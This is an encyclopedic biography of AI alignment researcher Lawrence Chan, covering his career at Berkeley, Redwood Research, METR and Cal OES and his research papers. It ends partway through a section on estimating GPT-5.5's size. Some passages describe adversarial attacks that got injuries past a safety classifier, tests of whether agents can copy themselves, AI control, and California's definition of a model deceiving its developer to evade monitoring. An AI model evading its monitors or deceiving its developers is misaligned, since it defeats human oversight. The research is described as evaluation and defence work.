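# Lawrence Chan: career and research in AI alignment, from Berkeley and Redwood Research to METR and the State of California

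## Education, employers and current position

Lawrence Chan is a researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Chan started working on alignment at the University of California, Berkeley, spent 2022 at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and in January 2023 joined ARC Evals, which later became METR. Chan's papers cover using people's behavior to infer what they want, working out what a neural network has learned, and measuring how much an AI agent can do on its own.

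Since at least November 2026, Chan has worked for the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. In January 2026 the agency also began receiving reports of serious incidents from the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The evidence for Chan's job there is thin, consisting mostly of one line that Chan wrote on a forum profile.

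### Pennsylvania and Berkeley

Chan's first degrees are from the University of Pennsylvania's M&T Program, which combines engineering with business at the Wharton School and leads to two bachelor's degrees. MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers in which Chan has been a mentor, lists them as a BAS in computer science and logic and a BS in economics. (Some shorter biographies have "business" in place of economics. Wharton's undergraduate business degree is a BS in economics, so there is no conflict.)

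At Pennsylvania, Chan worked with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how well people predict political events. Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on geopolitical questions in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The project became known for its "superforecasters", a small group who beat the other volunteers year after year. Chan used machine learning to assist the forecasting. Chan started in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in early 2016.

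Chan began a PhD at Berkeley in fall 2018, advised by Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. Dragan runs the InterACT Lab, which studies how robots and other AI systems can work with and around people. Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. CHAI's research starts from the idea that a machine should stay uncertain about human preferences and learn them from what people do, rather than pursue a fixed objective written in advance, because people are bad at writing down what they want. Chan belonged to both groups, and Chan's early papers on learning human values come out of this line of work.

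It is unclear whether Chan will finish the doctorate. Chan's profile on X described the PhD as "on leave". The METR staff biography, still online in June 2026, said Chan "was also a PhD student" and listed only the Pennsylvania degrees as completed. Berkeley had probably not awarded the PhD by then, but these sources don't establish whether Chan has withdrawn or is still on leave.

### Redwood Research, ARC Evals and METR

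In 2022 Chan worked at Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests alignment techniques on real language models. Redwood was then putting much of its effort into adversarial training and mechanistic interpretability, and Chan worked on both. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails, then training the model on them. Mechanistic interpretability is the work of figuring out the algorithm a neural network has learned from its weights and internal activity. Redwood has since become better known for research on "AI control", meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against the people who run it.

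In January 2023 Chan moved to ARC Evals, then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. The team ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do things that could enable serious harm. An early concern was whether a language model with access to tools and money could copy itself to new computers and keep running there. The center announced in September 2023 that the team would separate from it, and in December the team became an independent nonprofit called METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

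Chan stayed through the change as a Member of Technical Staff. METR now says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history, it measured what agents can do on a computer. More recently, its researchers have also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations fund its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, but it does accept large amounts of free use of their models. Some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid because METR needs access to the models it evaluates.

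Chan had turned from technical research toward policy before moving to a state agency. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chan wrote of "currently working on governance full time instead of technical alignment research". The comment mentions Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round, so it dates from that year or later. Chan didn't say what the governance work was, but around that time METR prototyped a scheme under which developers commit to stronger safeguards as their models reach measured levels of capability. Many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea.

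### Fund manager and board member

Chan wrote the forum comment while serving as a part-time manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people and projects that aim to reduce large-scale risks to humanity's future, many of them concerned with AI. Chan, a self-described "newbie fund manager", expressed interest in funding work that would give alignment researchers more time, and said that some of the governance projects funded through Lightspeed Grants were of this kind. The fund did little to solicit proposals, so it could only choose among the applications it received. Chan also wanted more well-thought-out governance projects, and community building that strengthened the existing community rather than recruiting large numbers of new people.

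Chan's LessWrong profile listed the fund until at least March 2025. By November 2026 it no longer did, so Chan had probably stepped down, though the date is uncertain.

Chan has also been on the board of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs events and programs for the field. Chan had joined by about the fifth year of the PhD, which would be the academic year 2022–23. It is uncertain whether Chan is still on the board.

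### The move to Cal OES

Chan posts as LawrenceC on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use. For years, Chan's profile listed METR as the current employer. On November 12, 2026, it read "Currently at Cal OES" and listed METR as a past employer.

Chan's X profile still named METR in May 2026, and METR's website still had Chan's staff biography in June. By November 24, Chan was no longer on METR's list of technical staff. These dates suggest that Chan changed jobs between June and mid-November, but people are often slow to update profiles and staff pages, so Chan could have left METR somewhat earlier. No announcement by Chan, METR or Cal OES has turned up, nor has a job title or start date.

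Lawrence Chan is a different person from Michael Chen, an AI Science Advisor at Cal OES who also came from METR and also did research at CHAI. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) announced Chen's appointment. CCST, the California Council on Science and Technology, places scientists in state government. Chen began in June 2026 and advises Cal OES's leadership on critical safety incidents, AI and cyber defense, and the risks that arise when developers use their own models internally, such as sabotage by AI agents.

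Chan could have arrived by the same route. According to CCST's job advertisement *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)*, the program places Senior AI Fellows and Science Advisors at Cal OES and the California Department of Technology. But no public source connects Chan with the program, and an ordinary staff job is just as possible. Cal OES has nearly 2,000 employees, according to *Shining a Spotlight on Staff*, the agency's undated feature on its staff.

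### What AI developers must report to the office

Cal OES has a role in AI policy under Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Chan may or may not be involved with the reports under that law.

The law covers "frontier developers", companies that train models using more computation than a set, very high threshold. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Cal OES receives two kinds of document through a confidential online portal. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains the portal to developers and the public.

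The first is the report of a critical safety incident. The law counts four things as such an incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

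CalMatters summarizes "catastrophic" as harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in theft or damage, from causes such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or an AI system that has escaped its operator's control.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police rather than Cal OES. The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold. Members of the public can also report incidents.

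The second document covers models that a company uses internally, perhaps long before anyone outside can use them. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from this use. They must do this every three months unless they give the agency written notice of another reasonable schedule. Only people with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

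Very little of this reaches the public. California's public records law does not apply to the reports, although Cal OES or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, which may show what kinds of failure are happening without identifying whose models failed.

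How much the law achieves therefore depends a good deal on the people at the agency who read the reports. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the expert report that shaped the bill, told CalMatters that the bill's practical effect would depend on how the state implements and enforces it. Ziosi and twelve co-authors write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), published for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

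The law's narrow definitions have already excluded a hack involving OpenAI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom has since moved toward stricter rules. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, he issued an executive order on September 18, 2026 telling state agencies to draw up recommendations by November 16 on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside AI companies, and emergency shutdown of models. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards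 and oversight. Chan's profile already named Cal OES as the current employer by November 12, six days before the announcement.

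## Research at Berkeley and Redwood Research

Chan's first work in alignment, at Berkeley, was on reward inference (also called inverse reinforcement learning), which means estimating what a person wants from their behavior. Chan's later projects dealt with language models and the inner workings of neural networks.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Most methods of reward inference assume that people choose well, apart from occasional random slips. If someone keeps arranging a desk one way, a robot using such a method concludes that the person likes it that way. This inference goes wrong when people are still finding out what they like. Chan studied that case in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), written with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Anca Dragan, one of Chan's PhD advisers.

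A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error. A player faces several slot machines, or "arms", with unknown odds, and has to balance trying new arms against playing the best one so far. In the assistive version, a person asks for an arm, but a robot decides which one to pull. The person sees whether the arm pays, while the robot sees only the person's requests. The pair's "regret" is how much less they earn than they would have by pulling the best arm every time.

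One crude strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", is to ask for the same arm again if it just paid and otherwise switch to another at random. A person who plays like this alone never settles on the best arm. But a robot that knows the rule can work out every payout from the person's requests, because the person asks for the arm it just pulled only if that arm paid. The robot can therefore play as well as if it had seen all the payouts. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this crude player had a regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, against 3.2 for the best strategy playing alone. How easy players were to help depended more on how much their requests revealed about which arm was best than on how well they did by themselves.

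The robot did much worse when its assumptions about the person were wrong. Chan and colleagues trained one robot to help somebody who already knew the best arm and made only occasional mistakes. When they paired it with people who were still learning, those people did worse than they would have with no help at all under four of the five learning strategies tested. For example, a person can try a good arm, have bad luck and give up on it. A robot that pulls the arm the person has asked for most often may never go back to the good one, so the person never finds out that it is good.

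In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied people who make systematic mistakes. They expected such people to be harder to learn from than perfectly rational ones, but often found them easier.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. A person can walk to either of two prizes. The far one is worth 4 to the person, and an observer wants to know whether the near one is worth 1 or 0. A perfect planner walks to the far prize in both cases, so the observer learns nothing. A short-sighted planner, who looks only a few steps ahead, doesn't consider the far prize and heads for the near one if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An observer who knows that the person is short-sighted can therefore tell from one walk what the near prize is worth.

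An observer who mistakes the same person for a good planner will wrongly infer that the person values the two prizes about equally, because a good planner would pick the near prize only if it were worth about as much as the far one. The far prize is in fact worth four times as much.

Random errors can also help an observer learn how much a person wants something. In the usual model of such errors, a person choosing between something worth θ and nothing takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), where β is higher for more careful people. A perfect chooser takes it every time, whether θ is 1 or 3, but someone with a β of 1 takes it about 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 95% if θ is 3. After enough choices, an observer can tell these values apart.

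To see how general this was, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating one's control over events. In small random environments, seven of the eight led to more accurate inferences about preferences than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths and with enough behavior to learn from. Irrationality also helped in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so an observer could learn almost nothing about which set the driver had. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the observer could learn about half of what there was to know.

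But this works only if the observer has a good model of the mistakes. When the observer wrongly attributed systematic mistakes to random error, the result could be worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial guess. Knowing the type of mistake, but not its exact strength, was often enough to do better than that. Both papers used only simulated people. Real people have many biases at once, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage would hold in practice.

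Other researchers extended the bandit model to people who avoid arms with uncertain payouts in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021). Chan wrote a paper with Harry Giles on people who learn as they go, and one with Avik Jain, Daniel Brown and Dragan on designing objectives for systems that plan only a short way ahead. Both are listed on dblp's *Lawrence Chan* page, which also includes papers by several other people with the same name.

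Chan came to think little of this research. In 2018, Chan had thought that one of the most important problems was how to use reward inference for "ambitious value learning", which roughly means trying to learn human values well enough for a powerful AI to act on them. In a 2024 post, *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, Chan wrote that "most of my work on this topic was basically useless". Chan did not dispute the papers' results, only their value for alignment. Chan gave no direct reason for this judgment, but described having assumed that the main difficulty was reward models too dumb to understand what people want. That assumption left out the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, and the danger that an AI will exploit what people can't see.

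### The injury classifier

At Redwood, Chan worked on making AI failures extremely rare. In some uses of AI, a single failure could be catastrophic, and a model that does well on average may still fail on inputs that are rare in training. Paul Christiano proposed trying adversarial training, which targets such inputs, on a simple task. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) reported the results. Chan was the third of twelve authors, who also included Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas.

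The task was to continue a story without injuring any characters. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system threw out any sentence that scored above a cutoff. An injury that the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 examples that contractors had labeled. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

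- Contractors wrote stories by hand, trying to get an injury past the classifier.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the stories that had worked, to produce more of them.
- Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When they clicked on a word, it offered replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

In one story that fooled the original classifier, a character claims to be fine, is told to look at their hand, and asks what about it. The continuation is "It's your only one!"

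Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found also seemed somewhat less blatant.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The team collected about 100,000 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after it. It was already reliable before the training because the team had set a very strict cutoff, rejecting any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. This threw out around a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people who compared the filtered and unfiltered stories thought they were about equally good. Other tasks may not allow such a strict cutoff, especially if there are only a few acceptable answers.

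The team originally wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and doubling the search time fell well short of that. AI Alignment Forum's *Adversarial Training* page credits the blog post that presented the work to Daniel Ziegler, Chan and Thomas. By September 2022 the team regretted the post's tone. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), called the earlier post "too positive" and said it had given a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished.

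By then a team member had used the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the continuation through. Finding this example took about 40 minutes.

Ziegler thought some of the team's choices were to blame. The team told contractors to get the score as low as they could, so they mostly wrote about borderline injuries, and the classifier got little training on obvious ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat the same tricks. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style.

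The task was also a poor stand-in for the danger the team had in mind. The classifier often failed because it couldn't recognize that somebody had been hurt, and a bigger model would probably do better without any progress on alignment. The team was more worried about an AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe deliberately.

Because of these problems, the project is only weak evidence for or against adversarial training. The team then moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, partly to find out whether training on weak attacks protects a model against stronger ones.

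### Causal scrubbing

Redwood was also trying to explain how networks work inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would propose an algorithm that a network might be using, then check it with experiments chosen for that case. In December 2022, *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2022) proposed a general test for such explanations. The other authors were Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Ryan Greenblatt, Jenny Nitishinskaya, Ansh Radhakrishnan, Shlegeris and Thomas. They listed their names alphabetically, so Chan's being first doesn't mean that Chan did the most. LessWrong's *causal scrubbing* page also lists Tao Lin, who wrote the software, as an author on the two posts with detailed results.

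The researcher starts by drawing the hypothesis as a graph, in which each step of the supposed algorithm corresponds to a part of the network. For example, a network might read three numbers and report whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis might be that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines their answers, while part C and the third number don't matter.

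If that is right, A should do the same job on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. Swapping A's output on one for its output on the other should therefore not make the network perform worse. C's output could be replaced with its output on any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps the hypothesis permits, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how much worse the network performs. A score of 100% means the network does as well as before, and 0% means it does no better than a baseline in which the researcher has scrambled the information that matters.

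Earlier tests often set part of a network to zero or to its average value. Chan and the other Redwood researchers preferred to use values that the part actually takes on other inputs, because zeros can put a network into a state it would never normally be in, and the network may then fail even if the hypothesis is correct.

They tried the method on a small network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". They hypothesized that three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the string, accounted for most of its performance. Two heads checked that the string started with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of both kinds. The third checked that open parentheses never outnumbered closed ones when counting from the right. This hypothesis recovered 93% of the network's performance. When they left out the check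 on the first parenthesis, the score fell to 88%, so the test could distinguish a better explanation from a slightly worse one.

Adding more detail about how the heads got their information lowered the score to 72%, and even that overstates how good the explanation was. About 26% of the strings balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave that probability would have had a loss, or average error, of about 0.57. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, partly because the network is very confident in its answers, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. The researchers later said they should have included this comparison, though they still thought the explanation was meaningful.

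*Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads* (2022) applied the test to a more familiar explanation, the standard account of induction heads. These heads help a language model continue a phrase it has already seen. If "Dursley" appears early in a text and "Durs" appears later, they make the model more likely to predict "ley". According to that account, one head labels each piece of text with the piece before it. An induction head then looks for a piece labeled "urs" and copies that piece, "ley".

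In a two-layer language model, this account recovered only 35% of what the induction heads contributed. The claim about what the heads copy recovered 90% by itself, but the claim about how they select what to look for recovered 51%. The team then revised the account so that the heads could match on the last three pieces of text rather than one, and included other heads in the first layer. The final version recovered 86%.

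The test has several known limits. A wrong hypothesis can pass if the feature it names nearly always occurs with the one the network uses. The test also can't check a claim about a property that only one input has, and it can be very slow on complicated hypotheses. A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a good score. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

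In a later review, Shlegeris called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution that mainly produced negative results. These results helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model, and wished the team had never tried.

The idea inspired other researchers to develop ACDC, an automated method for finding which parts of a network carry out a task. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed a closely related approach into a general theory of mechanistic interpretability.

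Chan had once thought that understanding deep networks in time to help with alignment was probably infeasible, and that understanding them at all might be impossible. By 2024, Chan was "pretty uncertain".

### Grokking and modular addition

Chan also co-wrote *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which explains a toy network in unusual detail. The paper studies grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, late in training, suddenly learns to solve new ones. dblp lists Neel Nanda, Chan, Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt as authors.

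The network's task was modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got these right but failed on nearly all the others. Thousands of training steps later, it quite suddenly learned those too.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network was adding numbers by treating them as angles. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. To add them, the network first computes the sine and cosine of each angle, then combines these using two identities from school trigonometry:

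- cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0.5
- sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° cos 150° + cos 270° sin 150° ≈ 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle of 2 o'clock, and 2 is the remainder when 9 + 5 is divided by 12. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

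On a single clock with 113 positions, neighboring answers would get almost the same score. The network solves this by adding up the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds, or "frequencies". Only the correct answer scores high on all of them. The main network in the paper used five key frequencies. According to the causal scrubbing post, removing these greatly increased the network's loss, while removing other frequencies at random had no effect.

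Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it earlier in training, using two main progress measures. "Restricted loss" is the network's error when it can use only the key frequencies, and it falls as the trigonometric algorithm improves. "Excluded loss" is the error on the training examples when the network can't use those frequencies, and it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

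The measures showed three phases. For roughly the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training examples. From then until about step 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric algorithm but still did badly on new pairs. It then removed what it had memorized, driven by a training penalty on large weights, and its performance on new pairs jumped only during this phase. The restricted loss had started to fall well before that, so the ability developed gradually, even though it looked sudden on the usual test.

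It would be hard to use these measures to predict an unexpected ability in a new model, because the researchers had to work out the finished algorithm before they could define the measures. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later showed that fairly small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for modular addition.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the work, arguing that networks learn the operations of many other mathematical groups with a general version of the same algorithm, which represents the group's elements as matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on permutations and concluded that these networks used a different method, based on subgroups and their shifted copies. Wilson Wu and colleagues then found structure that both explanations had missed.

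## Measuring what AI agents can do at ARC Evals and METR

In 2018, Chan thought behavioral evaluations, which judge an AI system by what it does rather than how it works inside, would be basically useless for very advanced AI. By 2024, Chan believed dangerous-capability evaluations could be "an important governance tool", according to *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*.

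Chan didn't explain this change in detail, but it fits with two other changes in Chan's views. In 2018, Chan expected AI to go from modest to overwhelming very quickly, which would leave little time to act on a test result. By 2024, Chan expected more gradual progress and thought that avoiding catastrophe would take governance as well as technical work. Test results can inform governance, as in METR's scheme for tying safeguards to measured capability. Chan worked on governance full time for a while and also co-wrote four papers on how to measure AI capability.

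### Early tests of AI agents

For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Chan and others at ARC Evals tested whether language models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. They built four simple agents, each combining a language model with tools for acting on a computer, and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest ones, though they made some progress on the rest. The team warned that these results offered little reassurance about the next generation of models.

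It is hard to tell from a dozen pass-or-fail results how an agent compares with a skilled person. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin, Chan and others, directly compared agents with human experts on seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but gained less from extra time.

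*HCAST* (2025), by David Rein, Chan and others, covers a wider range of work, including cybersecurity and ordinary software engineering. The researchers timed skilled people on the tasks under the same conditions as the agents. Agents at the time succeeded 70–80% of the time on tasks that took people less than an hour, but less than 20% of the time on those that took more than four hours.

### How the time horizon works

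In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) summarized this pattern with a single number, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Chan was the last of 26 authors, after METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes. Three of the others, Daniel Ziegler, Seraphina Nix and Tao Lin, had worked with Chan at Redwood.

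They used 170 tasks, of which 66 were very short new ones and nearly all the rest came from HCAST and RE-Bench. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. In an eight-hour task, the goal is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. The calculation has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.
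2. The agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the results. The researchers count each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. Fitting the curve gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

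Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For the 15-minute tasks, it gives 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, while its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real agents had a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

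GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the pace may have increased to a doubling every four months in 2024.

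Part of the reason was that later models recovered better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31 by GPT-4, the model mainly kept repeating an action that didn't work. This was true of only 2 of 32 failed attempts by the later model o1.

If the long-run trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. On the faster recent trend, it would probably do so in 2027 or even late 2026. These dates are for software tasks like those in the test, and Kwa and colleagues expected real forecasts to have larger errors than the calculation showed.

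### Newer models outgrow the tasks

METR kept measuring new models, but its tasks soon became too short to measure them precisely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. The next month, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra conceded that the forecast already looked much too conservative. But Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would need.

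METR had enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* already described the collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved so many of the tasks that METR could hardly distinguish between them. On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the estimates, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

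METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Chan was not a contributor. The researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

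### Disputes over the numbers

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, though people often take it to mean how long the agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

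An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of an employee's work. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project yet. To gauge how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues used problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, someone who knows the code well might do an eight-hour task in roughly half an hour to an hour and a half.

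The choice of tasks is harder to defend. Nearly all are software tasks that a computer can score, and when METR (2026) changed the collection in January, it acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. To find out whether cleaner tasks gave a false picture of progress, Kwa and colleagues had rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different. This is decent evidence for the trend, but Kwa and colleagues could not rule out slower progress on the full range of work that software engineers do.

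Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that progress on real work is much slower. OpenAI and Google had published data on how well AI did on their internal research tasks. Naam estimated that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are shaky because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a different index of AI ability instead of METR's own measurements. Some gap is to be expected, given how agents do on messy tasks. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend implies is a more serious challenge, since METR has always been more confident about the growth rate than about any one horizon. But that comparison covers only June to October 2026.

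The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also questioned what a given increase in time horizon means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalyzed METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

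METR's calculation also treats the human times as exact, although for 29% of the 228 tasks the time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement from people's successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves changed more. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

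Kwa and colleagues argued that even a large error in measuring the length of models' horizons makes only a modest difference to a forecast. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate stays about the same. At one doubling every seven months, a horizon that is ten times too long puts the forecast off by about two years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR was fairly confident of one to four doublings a year. The argument is less helpful for the newest models, because few tasks are long enough to test them.

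### The size of GPT-5.5

In May 2026, Chan and Ben Sturgeon, who was in the same writing program, checked an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, or weights. The estimate came from a paper that Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, had released that spring.

Li's idea was that a network can store only so many facts per parameter, so the number of obscure facts a model knows is a clue to its size. Li put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Models gained credit for right answers, lost it for wrong ones, and got nothing for declining to answer. Li then fitted a line to the average scores of 89 models whose sizes are public:

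score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The equation can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. A score of 0.72 implies 10 trillion parameters, while 0.62 implies only about 2 trillion, so a scoring error of 0.1 can change the estimate about fivefold.

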